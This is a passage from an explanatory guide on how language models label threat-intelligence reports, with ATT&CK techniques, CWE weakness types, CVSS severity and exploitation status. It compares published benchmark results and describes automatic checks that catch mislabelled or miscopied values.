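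Ten notes per sentence raised the F1 of Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, from 0.11 to 0.39 on the expert-labelled sentences, and 25 notes raised it to 0.40. Both scores are slightly above the 0.35 that GPT-5.2 reached without notes. The notes also improved every other method on these sentences when used to correct its labels, though GPT-5.2 gained only 0.03 to 0.08. A security team could write similar notes by hand for the pairs of techniques that its own model confuses most often.

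### Several reports on one campaign

Single reports often cover only part of an attack. Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Reports*, tested whether combining reports helps. They used 90 reports on three well-known cases: the malicious SolarWinds software updates, the backdoor in the Linux compression tool XZ Utils, and the attacks on a flaw in the logging library Log4j. They left out reports that already listed ATT&CK numbers.

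The researchers compared 29 methods. Six match words and grammatical patterns, 15 are classifiers (smaller language models trained to choose from a fixed list of labels), and eight use Llama 3.1 8B with various prompts, retrieval and further training. They ran each method on every report separately, then merged the method's labels for each campaign into one list.

The median F1 of the Llama methods rose from 0.48 on single reports to 0.60 on the merged lists. The median for the word-matching methods also rose, from 0.57 to 0.65, but the median for the classifiers fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The paper's headline gain of 26 per cent is the relative increase for the Llama methods alone.

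These differences could come from the data as well as from merging, because the single-report scores come from two other datasets. The classifiers in particular were tested on reports unlike those they had trained on, which probably explains much of their decline. Merging also has a drawback, because a technique that the model wrongly finds in one report stays on the list for the whole campaign.

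How each campaign's list of techniques grew as reports were added is better evidence for combining reports. Recall rose steeply over the first five to ten reports, and most methods gained little after 10 to 15. A team may need more than that, because Haque and colleagues added the most productive reports first, and identifying those requires already knowing the correct techniques. Longer reports contributed more correct techniques, while readability made no consistent difference. Even with all the reports, the best F1 was 0.79 for SolarWinds and 0.55 for XZ Utils.

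Many of the remaining errors were near misses. The researchers compared each of the best method's wrong labels with the most similar correct technique. The two shared at least one tactic, meaning that they served the same kind of goal, for 40 per cent of the 15 wrong SolarWinds labels, 50 per cent of the 26 for XZ Utils and 79 per cent of the 24 for Log4j. These samples are small, and some matches are coincidental because a tactic can contain dozens of techniques.

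The paper's conclusion gives 33.3 per cent as the share of errors with a common tactic, but in its results that figure is the share of wrong SolarWinds labels whose official description closely resembles that of a correct label.

### Listing behaviours first and verifying later

A model that reads a report once and returns a list of techniques has to find every action and assess each label at the same time. Cheng and colleagues separated these two jobs in a four-step system called TTPrint, renamed CTI2TTP in the current version of their paper.

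1. **List the behaviours.** A model breaks the report into single actions and keeps details such as tool names and commands. From the macro sentence, it could list that the macro drops a script, that the script starts PowerShell, and that PowerShell downloads a module.
2. **Find the evidence.** An ordinary program looks for the passage of up to five sentences that shares the most words and phrases with each behaviour, and gives common words less weight.
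3. **Propose techniques.** The model sees only the behaviour and its passage, and names five candidate techniques. For the download, these might include T1105, T1059 and T1071, which covers communication through ordinary web protocols.
4. **Verify each candidate.** The model compares the passage with ATT&CK's definition of the candidate and gives a score from 0 to 1. The system keeps candidates that score at least 0.7.

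In one test report, the system proposed T1090 (Proxy) for the attackers' use of fake IP addresses. It then rejected the label because the definition requires traffic to pass through an intermediary, and the passage didn't mention one.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on 150 full reports that they collected and their three annotators labelled. With GPT-4o, the system reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o given a single step-by-step prompt. It scored 0.76 on 21 reports from TRAM, an older collection, after three annotators had corrected the reports' labels. They then removed one step of the system at a time and retested it with GPT-4o on their own 150 reports.

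| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Without listing behaviours | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Without finding evidence | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Without verification | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Listing behaviours mainly improved recall, and verification mainly improved precision, as intended. Recall also fell without verification, which is odd because a filter can only remove labels. The likely cause is that the version without verification instead dropped proposals below a minimum confidence, including some correct ones.

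The gain depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 0.65 to 0.71, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Both had scored higher than GPT-4o with a single prompt. The threshold of 0.7 may suit GPT-4o especially well, since Cheng and colleagues based it on an analysis of GPT-4o's scores on the same 150 reports. Raising it to 0.85 increased Gemini's score to 0.71. A team that adopts this design can therefore expect a gain closer to Claude's than to GPT-4o's, and would need to reset the threshold for its own model.

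The system makes about 48 model calls per report, takes 92 seconds and costs 23 cents with GPT-4o. A single step-by-step prompt takes 6 seconds and costs about one cent. The extra cost is small if an analyst would otherwise spend minutes on each wrong label.

She and her colleagues also separate extraction from judgement, and mark each behaviour as observed, background, advice or speculation. This would help with the invented report's reference to 2023, since a technique from the group's earlier attacks shouldn't count as part of the March break-in. After the model chooses labels, a program rejects any that lack adequate evidence from the report. Across 55 reports, this last check removed 25 wrong labels and three correct ones, which raised precision only from 0.37 to 0.38.

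### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

The best F1 scores in these studies range from 0.22 to 0.87, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers scored | Possible labels | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Each sentence | 211 techniques | 0.22, or 0.32 with retrieval |
| Meng, Jiang and colleagues | Each sentence, with one correct label | Techniques only | 0.40 on expert-labelled sentences with Qwen3-32B |
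| Haque and colleagues | All reports on a campaign together | Techniques only | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Each full report | Techniques only | 0.76 and 0.87 |
| She and colleagues | Each full report | 651 techniques and sub-techniques | 0.32, or 0.39 without sub-techniques |

A model's recall can differ greatly depending on whether it is scored by sentence or by report. If ten sentences of a report describe PowerShell and the model labels only one of them T1059, its recall is 0.1 by sentence but 1 by report, because one correct label is enough to put T1059 on the model's list of techniques for the report.

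The averaging method also affects the score. Ryan and colleagues pooled all labels, which gave common techniques the most weight, and the ten most frequent made up about half of the dataset. When they weighted every technique equally, DeepSeek's score fell from 0.22 to 0.14.

The answer keys also differ in how complete they are. She and colleagues took theirs from ATT&CK's pages on malware, which cite reports as evidence for particular techniques, while Cheng and colleagues had people read every sentence. The ATT&CK pages may omit techniques that a report describes, and a model that correctly identifies an omitted technique loses precision.

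Two of the studies gave GPT-4o a plain prompt for a whole report and ignored sub-techniques, so their results can be compared directly. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.10 on the corrected TRAM reports, 0.27 on the reports of She and colleagues, and 0.44 on the 150 reports of Cheng and colleagues. The model was the same and the prompts were similar, so most of the difference must come from the test material.

Methods also score lower on unfamiliar data. In tests by Meng, Jiang and colleagues, the classifier TTPXHunter scored 0.88 on sentences like those in its training data and 0.31 on the expert-labelled ones. Büchel and colleagues found that classifiers and language models did best when the researchers fixed the list of possible techniques in advance. When any ATT&CK technique could appear, older word-matching software did better than both. The researchers concluded that current methods were "not yet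 reliable enough for fully automatic practical use". Their tests predate the newest systems, but later results do not overturn this conclusion, because the highest scores come from a benchmark built by the tested system's own developers.

### What a wrong label does to detection coverage

Many organisations keep a chart of ATT&CK techniques and mark those that their detection rules can recognise. They compare it with the techniques in recent reports to decide which rule to write next. A wrong label adds a technique the attacker didn't use to this comparison and leaves out the one they did. If the record for the invented break-in contains T1133 (remote-access services) instead of T1190 (attacks on internet-facing applications), the team may improve its monitoring of VPN logins and still be unable to detect the attack on the file-transfer server. If the team already has a rule for T1133, the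 chart will wrongly show that the company can detect this attack.

Missing labels also affect preventive measures. Haque and colleagues mapped techniques to security controls, such as monitoring for intrusions or checking suppliers. The best method found about 90 per cent of the techniques, but these mapped to only about 77 per cent of the necessary controls. The loss can grow because several controls may be linked to one missed technique and to no others on the list.

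A correct technique label doesn't guarantee detection. According to Virkud and colleagues, two products that cover the same technique do not consistently detect the same threats. A rule for T1059.001 might recognise one suspicious PowerShell command and miss another.

### When a broader label is safer

A pipeline can reduce errors by choosing a label no more specific than the evidence. If a report mentions only that attackers "ran scripts", that supports T1059 but not its PowerShell sub-technique, T1059.001. In the tests by She and colleagues, ignoring sub-techniques raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.39.

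The remaining errors are between techniques, and dropping the sub-technique doesn't help with those. T1547.001 becomes T1547, which is still different from T1112. In such cases, the pipeline can go up another level and record only the tactic. For the sentence about administrative credentials, T1003 and T1552 both belong to the tactic Credential Access, which has the number TA0006:

```json
{
  "behaviour": "acquired administrative credentials from the server",
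  "label": "TA0006",
  "level": "tactic",
  "candidates": ["T1003", "T1552"],
  "missing_evidence": "where the credentials were stored",
  "attack_version": "20.1"
}
```

When a report mentions data theft without describing the method, the correct label is the tactic "Exfiltration" rather than a specific technique. In one of She and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o assigned T1048, the technique of sending data out through an alternative protocol, although the cited passage didn't name any protocol.

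A tactic or a parent technique is precise enough for counting trends or deciding which logs to collect, but not for writing a detection rule. For example, a rule for PowerShell won't detect a Python script, although both fall under T1059. If an action needs the exact technique, the pipeline should send the passage and the candidate techniques to an analyst. Until the analyst chooses one, the coverage chart should show the technique as unknown, even if the team has a rule for one of the candidates.

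## Classifying vulnerabilities and their exploitation status

A record also needs labels for the vulnerability itself, and people often confuse them. "Exploitable", for example, can mean that somebody has published code for an attack, that criminals are using the attack, or that the attack would work against the company's own servers.

| Label | Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
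| Weakness type (CWE) | What mistake in the software causes the flaw? | CVE record |
| Severity (CVSS) | How hard is the attack, and how much damage would it do? | CVE record |
| Exploit code | Has anyone published a program that carries out the attack? | Exploit collections such as Exploit-DB, GitHub |
| Observed exploitation | Have attackers used the flaw? | KEV catalogue, vendors' advisories, incident reports |
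| Predicted exploitation (EPSS) | How likely is exploitation in the next 30 days? | FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System |
| Local exploitability | Would the attack work in this network? | The company's own inventory and settings |

A model can get a flaw's severity right and its exploitation status wrong. *POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a report on CVE-2021-34527, a flaw in the Windows print spooler, the service that manages print jobs. In the report, a logged-in remote attacker sends the spooler a crafted network request and makes it load malicious code. A model can work out from this that the attack comes over the network and needs a login, which are two components of the severity score. But it can't tell from the report whether attackers use the flaw. The KEV catalogue lists the flaw as exploited, so a model that enters "exploited: no" from the report alone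 is wrong.

The report also mentions a "module", a ready-made part of an attack tool, so exploit code exists. A model that took this as proof of exploitation would be right about CVE-2021-34527 but wrong about many other flaws. The dataset for the revised paper, *POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), contains about 6,800 references to exploit code but only about 800 vulnerabilities from the KEV catalogue. Even a flaw in the catalogue may pose no danger to a particular server, for instance if the administrator has switched off the spooler.

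### How eight components make a severity score

A formula calculates the CVSS score, so only the choice of inputs requires judgement. Version 3.1, which the studies below use, has eight inputs. Attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction describe how hard the attack is. Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the damage. The last, scope, records whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable software.

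Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *AthenaBench*, give the example of a flaw in AutoGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents. An attacker hides a command in the name of a branch, a separate copy of the project's code, and submits the branch to the project on GitHub. An automated check then runs the command. The reference answer has these values, to which the CVSS standard assigns fixed weights:

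| Component | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High for all three | 0.56 each |

Damage = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

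The sum is 9.76, which the standard rounds up to 9.8, a critical score.

Suppose a model wrongly labels the flaw as requiring an ordinary login. The weight for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.62, the ease of attack falls to 2.84, and the sum of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8. This one error moves the flaw from critical to high, so a team that patches critical flaws first will get to it later. If the model labels the flaw as requiring administrator rights, the score drops to 7.2.

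The first mistake is easy to make because submitting code on GitHub does require an account. The reference answer doesn't count this as a privilege, presumably because anyone can open an account for free. A reviewer who sees only "8.8" can't find such a disagreement, so the record should store all eight values, and a program should calculate the score from them. Tang and colleagues use a program for this step because a model that estimates the score directly would only add errors.

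### Benchmark results for weakness types and severity

Choosing a CWE entry means separating the cause of a flaw from its consequences. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) cites MITRE's guidance on CVE-2018-15506, a flaw in the media software BubbleUPnP. The description names an "XML External Entity" attack, in which a data file makes the program open other files or addresses, and then lists what attackers could achieve, such as reading files or capturing passwords. The right label is CWE-611, which covers this mishandling of XML. The list of consequences doesn't help identify it, and a model that focuses on the stolen passwords may choose a weakness in password storage instead.

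CTIBench was an early test of both tasks. It used 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024 for each and took the correct answers from the NVD.

| Model | Correct CWE | Average error in CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.0% | 1.31 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 1.57 points |
| Gemini 1.5 | 66.6% | 1.09 points |

All three average errors are larger than the one-point change that moved the AutoGPT flaw out of the critical band. Gemini was the worst of the three at identifying weakness types and the best at scoring severity, so a model that does well on one label may do poorly on the other.

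AthenaBench, the successor, has 2,000 vulnerabilities for each task, all published between January and July 2025. Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5 had the best overall score, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models generally did better at rating severity than at tasks such as identifying attackers or recommending defences.

AthenaBench is probably easier than classifying vulnerabilities in daily work. Its CWE task includes only vulnerabilities with exactly one weakness type and a description of at least 25 words, while a pipeline also has to handle shorter descriptions and flaws with several weakness types. The 2025 records and their labels may also have been in newer models' training data. A team can reduce this problem by testing its model on vulnerabilities published after the model's training ended, although NIST now enriches fewer records, which leaves fewer official labels to compare with.

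### Training on answers that a program can check

A program can check many of these labels against a reference answer. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to train small open models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Its 32,000 training examples cover 16 tasks, including mapping CVE records to CWE entries, CVSS components and ATT&CK techniques.

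For each example, the model writes eight answers, and a program scores each from 0 to 1. A CWE number has to match the reference, while a CVSS answer scores higher the closer it is to the reference. Training then makes the better answers more likely. If all eight score 0, the model learns nothing from that example. This is common with rare labels, since CWE alone had 944 entries in January 2026.

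The researchers therefore added a step for examples where none of the eight answers is fully correct. They give a slowly updated copy of the model the right answer as a hint and prompt it to generate a short explanation. Filters discard explanations that are poor or reveal that the answer was provided. The researchers then train the model on the remaining explanations and the original question, without the hint. CVSS doesn't need this step because even a wrong score earns partial credit.

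The table shows the results on AthenaBench. Minerva reports severity as a percentage, calculated as 1 minus the average error divided by 7.7. The table converts this back into points.

| Model | Correct CWE, before and after | CVSS error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% → 68.8% | 1.85 → 0.95 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.2% → 57.2% | 7.48 → 1.76 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.6% → 64.8% | 2.39 → 1.59 points |
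| Qwen3 4B | 45.6% → 59.9% | 1.81 → 1.54 points |

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format. An average error of 7.48 points is hard to reach by misjudging flaws, and the test counts an answer as empty if its software can't read it. The added step also didn't help every model. Qwen3 4B had a CVSS error of only 0.92 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Across 12 benchmarks and the four models, the full method scored 15.8 percentage points higher than the untrained models and 4.3 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the version of each model partly by its results on 900 questions that also appear in the final tests.

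Even the best of these small models gives the wrong weakness type for about three in ten vulnerabilities. These models are useful mainly to teams that can't send confidential reports to an outside company. None of these studies reports CWE or CVSS results for the leading models of late 2026, so a team that uses one has to measure its accuracy itself.

### From a vulnerability to ATT&CK techniques

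Linking a CVE record to ATT&CK shows a team which of its detection rules might catch an attack on a new flaw. This task differs from labelling behaviour in prose because the record describes a software fault and often contains little information about what attackers do with it.

Official tables offer a shortcut by linking CWE entries to CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, and CAPEC to ATT&CK. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, examined the output of CVE2CAPEC, a program that follows these links, for 39,156 vulnerabilities from 2024. The program assigned techniques to 88 per cent of them, but usually too many. The median was eight, and 19 per cent received 20 or more. More than half of the vulnerabilities with labels received T1574.007, which involves tricking a computer into starting the wrong program.

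CVE-2024-21732 is correctly classified as CWE-79, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant a script in a web page that other people open. The official tables link CWE-79 through 48 attack patterns to the technique T1027, for disguising files, and to two variants of T1574, none of which is related to the flaw. A pipeline can therefore store the wrong techniques even when it starts with the right weakness type and follows the official links correctly.

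Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre CIRCL, instead trained a classifier on labels by MITRE's analysts. They combined two collections into a labelled set of 1,207 vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the analysts had recorded how an attacker exploits the flaw, the direct effect, and what that effect makes possible. Because the collections used different ATT&CK versions, the researchers first converted old technique numbers to their replacements. They kept 121 vulnerabilities for testing and limited the classifier to 57 techniques with enough training examples.

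The classifier ranks techniques for an analyst to confirm. Its first five suggestions included an average of 67 per cent of the correct techniques, compared with 32 per cent for a simpler method that matches the wording of the CVE description against ATT&CK's definitions. The classifier still performed poorly on rare techniques, and its F1 was only 0.18 when every technique counted equally.

For CVE-2021-44077, a flaw in the help-desk software ServiceDesk Plus, the analysts listed 12 techniques. Two of the classifier's first five suggestions were among them: T1190, for attacking an internet-facing application, and T1505, which includes installing a hidden web shell. CIRCL publishes such suggestions on its vulnerability website with a warning that no analyst has verified them.

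The researchers then tested whether a language model could enlarge the answer set with little effort. The best model they tried, Qwen 3.5 with 122 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.39 against the analysts' labels on the test set, and 57 per cent of the techniques it chose were ones the analysts had not chosen. Adding its labels to the training data did not help.

| Training data | Correct techniques in the first five | F1, every technique weighted equally |
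|---|---|---|
| Analysts' labels only | 0.673 | 0.177 |
| With 297 vulnerabilities labelled by the model | 0.655 | 0.169 |
| With 984 vulnerabilities labelled by the model | 0.651 | 0.151 |

The differences in the middle column are within the normal variation between runs. The decline for rare techniques is clearer, and these were the techniques the extra data should have helped with. By contrast, adding the last 250 or so vulnerabilities with analysts' labels raised the share in the first five by 0.017. Better labels from a stronger model, or labels that people have reviewed, might still work.

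The apparent benefit of the model's labels disappeared when the researchers used separate data to choose which version of the classifier to report. Earlier, a single run had suggested that the labels did harm, and a comparison over five runs had suggested that they helped. The researchers had saved the classifier 40 times during each run and reported the version that did best on the test set, so luck affected every score. Three identical runs gave 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. A team that compares two prompts on about 120 vulnerabilities should likewise distrust a difference of a few points.

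### Rating the threat level of an event

Some platforms use a broader rating than CVSS. In MISP, an open-source platform for sharing intelligence, analysts can mark an event as a high, medium or low threat. An event may combine a vulnerability with malware, addresses and a suspected attacker. MISP has no formula for setting the threat level.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) tested open models on assigning threat levels to 1,622 public MISP events. The researchers gave each model a definition of the three levels and compared its answers with the levels that experts had assigned. About 68 per cent of the events were low, so a program that always answers "low" would be right that often. The researchers therefore averaged the F1 scores for the three levels, a measure on which such a program scores only 0.271.

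The best model without extra training, Command R+, scored 0.313 and was right for 32 per cent of the events. The models tended to rate low threats as medium or high, which fills the top of a ticket queue with events that can wait.

Training on 111 examples of each level raised the best score to 0.574, achieved by Llama 3.3 70B. It gave the right level for 70 per cent of the events, only two percentage points more than always answering "low" would, but it also recognised some of the serious cases. Models trained on all the events, most of which were low, answered "low" more than 90 per cent of the time. Presenting the events as short, structured text instead of JSON improved the averaged F1 of every model compared.

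These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The expert ratings come from many organisations, which may use the levels differently, so even a perfect analyst would probably disagree with some of them. A team that wants to assign threat levels automatically needs examples that its own staff have rated under written rules.

### Ranking vulnerabilities with POLAR

POLAR estimates each threat's severity and probability of exploitation separately, then ranks the threats by both. It first splits a report into individual threats and collects evidence on each, with sources and dates. For severity, a model chooses a value for each CVSS component from the relevant passages, and a program calculates the score. The model also receives the events in order, such as the flaw's disclosure, the first exploit code and a KEV listing, and estimates the probability of exploitation within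 30 days.

The 2026 evaluation uses about 12,800 incidents. NDCG@5 measures how closely the top five threats in the model's list match the ideal top five, with the most weight on the highest places. With POLAR, GPT-5 scored 87.3 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.8. Without it, they scored about 60 and about 61. Kendall's tau is based on the order of every pair of threats, and GPT-5's value of 0.78 means it put roughly 89 per cent of pairs in the right order.

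Separating the threats mattered most. Without that step, GPT-5's score fell to 80.1, compared with 82.4 without the severity analysis and 83.8 without the exploitation analysis. For Llama 3 70B, leaving out the exploitation analysis made almost no difference.

The reference ranking, however, relies on official CVSS scores and EPSS forecasts, so POLAR partly reproduces numbers that a pipeline could download. Agreement with EPSS forecasts does not show that a ranking predicts which flaws attackers will use. Testing that would require waiting 30 days and comparing the forecasts with observed attacks.

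POLAR's forecasts are also weakest when the risk changes suddenly, for example after someone releases exploit code. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical error was about 0.1 percentage points when the risk was rising or falling steadily and about 6 points when it jumped. After a jump, the model predicted the direction of the trend correctly in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for steady trends.

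The approach makes most sense for new flaws that have no CVE number, official score or EPSS forecast yet. Tang and colleagues tested this case separately, and POLAR scored 71.2 on NDCG@5, compared with 60.3 for a model on its own. That is good enough to help an analyst decide what to read first, but official data should replace the estimate as soon as they appear.

### What to look up and what to judge

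Asking a model for a fact that is already in a catalogue only adds a chance of error. In the 2025 version of POLAR, nine models had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.95 on exploitation status. A program that queries the KEV catalogue with the correct CVE number gets the listing right every time.

| Label | Look up | Leave to a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness type | The CWE entry in the CVE record | A missing entry, or one too general to be useful |
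| Severity | The components that the issuer or NIST set | Missing components, each with a supporting quotation |
| Exploit code | Exploit-DB, GitHub and the references in the CVE record | Whether the code works |
| Observed exploitation | KEV and the vendor's advisory | Whether another report describes a real attack or only a risk |
| Predicted exploitation | The current EPSS value | Flaws that have no EPSS value |
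| Local exploitability | The company's inventory, network plan and settings | Whether the attack's conditions apply |

Anyone can upload a file and call it an exploit, so a lookup can't show whether exploit code works. A pipeline that only counted exploit files would have recorded exploit code for the six invented SQLite flaws that Berger tested.

EPSS gives each vulnerability two easily confused numbers: the probability that it will be exploited and a percentile that ranks it against all the others. Because attackers exploit few vulnerabilities, a vulnerability can rank above 90 per cent of the rest and still have a low probability. A program that treats the percentile as a probability will greatly overestimate the danger.

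Whether a flaw can be exploited in a particular company's systems takes the most judgement to decide, and public sources can't answer this question. Tang and colleagues describe a flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates software development, which lets an attacker read files through the Jenkins command-line interface without logging in. An analyst has to find out whether outsiders can reach that interface and whether the installed plug-ins change the risk. A model can list these conditions from the advisory, but it can check them only with the company's own data.

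**Absence from KEV does not show that a flaw is unexploited.** A listing is strong evidence that attackers have used a flaw somewhere. A missing entry may only mean that no victim noticed the attack, that nobody reported it, or that CISA has not confirmed it yet. Other observers disagree too, as the gap between VulnCheck's and Google's counts for 2026 illustrates. The record should therefore give the result of the search and its date instead of "exploited: false". For CVE-C, the flaw that the invented report mentions only because of its patch, an entry in early April could look like this:

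```json
{
  "cve": "CVE-C",
  "weakness": "unknown",
  "severity": {"score": 8.8, "set_by": "vendor",
    "vector": "AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H"},
  "exploit_code": {"result": "none found", "checked": "2026-04-02"},
  "kev": {"result": "not listed", "checked": "2026-04-02"},
  "other_exploitation_reports": [],
  "epss": {"probability": 0.02, "date": "2026-04-02"},
  "exploitable_here": "unknown"
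}
```

If the vendor's advisory reports attacks before CISA lists the flaw, the pipeline adds the advisory to "other_exploitation_reports" and leaves the KEV field unchanged. A patching rule can then bring the deadline forward if there is either a KEV listing or another report of exploitation.

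## Automatic checks before a record is accepted

Once a model has filled in and labelled a record, programs can check it before anything else uses it. The fastest checks take a fraction of a second, while the slowest need several more model calls. A pipeline should therefore run the fastest checks first and stop processing a record as soon as it fails one.

### Format, permitted labels and catalogue numbers

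Format validation checks the record against a schema, which lists the fields, which of them are required and the type of value each can hold. It rejects a record with a missing bracket, a date field containing "last spring" or a relationship that points to a nonexistent object. The program can then return the error message to the model for another attempt. *IntelMQ.AI*, a set of slides from hack.lu on adding a language model to the open-source feed processor IntelMQ, describes combining type checking with a feedback loop in this way.

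None of the four kinds of error makes a record invalid, so format validation catches none of them. It can also encourage fabrication. If the schema requires a fixed version and the report gives none, a model that gets the record back with the message "field missing" may invent one. Every compulsory field therefore needs to accept "unknown".

Some fields have a limited number of valid values, such as the role of a vulnerability or an ATT&CK technique. The schema can list them all, and some software enforces the list while the model is writing by blocking any continuation that would produce an unlisted value. This prevents invented technique numbers, and retired ones too if the list is current. The model can still choose the wrong label from the list. Ryan and colleagues gave their models a list of all 211 techniques, and most of the labels were still wrong.

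Meng and colleagues tested a similar measure against failures caused by outdated or mismatched standards, which occurred in 2.68 per cent of cases with general-purpose models. Supplying valid ATT&CK numbers and scoring rules with the retrieved text, and checking proposed labels early, reduced this to 1.15 per cent. Also instructing the model to choose from a list or answer "unknown" reduced it to 0.65 per cent.

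There are too many CVE numbers for such a list, so the program looks each one up in the CVE records. A number with one wrong digit may still appear there but belong to another flaw, so the program should also compare the product names. If the model has changed CVE-A to the number of a printer flaw, for example, the lookup will return a printer, while the model's record names a file-transfer server.

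Lookups also catch some outdated facts, such as a CVE record that its issuer has since rejected, a technique that MITRE has revoked or a vulnerability that CISA has just added to the KEV catalogue. The program detects the withdrawn version 4.2 only if it also checks the vendor's bulletin. CVE-B and CVE-C pass because both numbers are real and belong to the right products.

A technique number can be missing from a catalogue without being fabricated. In *TRACE-CTI*, Valletta, Longo and colleagues (2026) collected technique labels from models and human annotators and found 101 numbers absent from version 19.1 of ATT&CK. Models may have invented some of them, but others may be retired techniques or labels from an older catalogue. The researchers kept all 101 and marked them for investigation. A program can first check older versions of the catalogue for such a number.

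### Valid STIX with the wrong hashes

*Trust But Verify* (Peterson, 2025), a study published by the security training organisation SANS, tested how well models copy values into STIX. Peterson gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o 200 indicators of compromise (technical traces of an attack), made up of IP addresses, URLs and MD5 hashes (32-character fingerprints of files). The models only had to put each value into the right format, without interpreting it.

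Every output was valid STIX, but the values did not always match the originals. Gemini did better overall, but both models often left out hashes or converted them incorrectly. The errors were inconsistent, so a team could not simply write a rule to correct them.

In STIX, the pattern for the MD5 hash of an empty file looks like this:

```text
[file:hashes.MD5 = 'd41d8cd98f00b204e9800998ecf8427e']
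```

A format check that requires 32 characters will catch an MD5 file hash with a character missing, but not one in which the model has changed an "e" to a "c". A scanner that searches for the altered hash will miss the malicious program it was meant to find. A wrong digit in an IP address can also pass a format check and make a firewall block an innocent company.

Both models are old, but newer ones also make copying errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro could reproduce long strings made up of two symbols and convert lists of measurements into Python code. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50 per cent.

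The researchers suspect that a model keeps its place by finding text that matches what it has just written, and loses its place when similar passages recur. They therefore tested repetitive strings, and accuracy fell further when a string contained more exact repetitions. These results probably exaggerate the risk for a single hash, which is short and has little repetition. A table of several hundred web addresses that differ by a few characters is closer to what they tested.

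Models can also miscopy strings without repetition. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters on contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings that resemble cryptographic keys. The models typically erred by replacing text in the middle with a plausible alternative or by continuing past the correct stopping point. Most errors occurred where the model scored one continuation only slightly above another. The paper's add-on, CopyGen, proposes a stretch of the source and adjusts the model's scores in such close cases. It raised the share of exact copies by about 35 per cent relative to the unmodified models, but some errors remained.

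Omissions are harder to notice than altered characters. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes models that skipped or duplicated values when copying long lists of constants into a program. The program could still run and pass superficial tests. Some models copied short lists reliably, but none consistently copied the longer ones in full.

In an exact comparison, a program detects altered values by searching the source for every hash, address and number in the record. It first has to undo harmless differences in formatting. Reports often write a web address with "hxxp" and "[.]" so that nobody clicks on it by accident, and PDF files may split a hash across two lines. To detect omissions, the program also has to collect every value in the source and check that each is either in the record or on a list of deliberate exclusions.

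This catches fabricated and altered values, but background mentions, outdated facts and wrong technique labels still get through.

**Ordinary code can find hashes, addresses and CVE numbers in the source, so it should also copy them, and the model should never have to retype them.** *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025) presents LANCE, which works this way. Pattern-matching software first collects all possible indicators, and a language model then labels each as a real indicator or not and gives a reason.

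A pipeline can go further and give each value a short reference, which the model returns in place of the value:

```json
{
  "ref": "value-7",
  "label": "attacker-controlled domain",
  "evidence": "sentence-31"
}
```

The program then replaces "value-7" with the stored domain. The model can still attach the label to the wrong reference, but it can't change a character of the domain. Values that appear only in a screenshot still need separate treatment.

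### When a real quotation doesn't support the claim

For claims that involve interpretation, the pipeline can require a supporting passage, a practice known as evidence anchoring. A program can easily confirm that the passage occurs in the report. Whether it supports the claim is a separate question, as this record for the invented break-in shows:

```json
{
  "claim": "CVE-B exploited in the logistics break-in",
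  "evidence": "The same group used CVE-B, a flaw in a VPN gateway"
}
```

A quotation can match the report word for word and still mislead. It might stop before the words "against other companies in 2023", leave out a "not", or come from a paragraph about what attackers could do in theory. The pipeline should store at least the whole sentence, and preferably the heading and the surrounding sentences.

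Meng and colleagues describe a threat report that cited PrintNightmare, the print spooler flaw CVE-2021-34527. Microsoft's monthly bulletin listed PrintNightmare with many other flaws, and GPT-5 concluded that attackers had exploited all of them in the same campaign. Each CVE number came from a real passage, but the passages showed only that Microsoft had published the patches together.

To prevent this, the researchers require a quotation and a stated type of relation for every link, and they reject links supported only by both items being named in the same document. With these instructions, such errors fell from 4.62 to 1.85 per cent in general-purpose models. They fell to 1.05 per cent when the retrieval step also gave less weight to names that a report mentions only in passing.

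TRACE-CTI shows that an unbroken link to the source proves little. It is a storage system for ATT&CK labels that keeps the labels a model has proposed separate from those the organisation trusts. Each proposed label stays linked to the source sentence, the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the run. A label enters the trusted collection only with a recorded reason, which can be a human annotation, an analyst's approval or agreement between different models.

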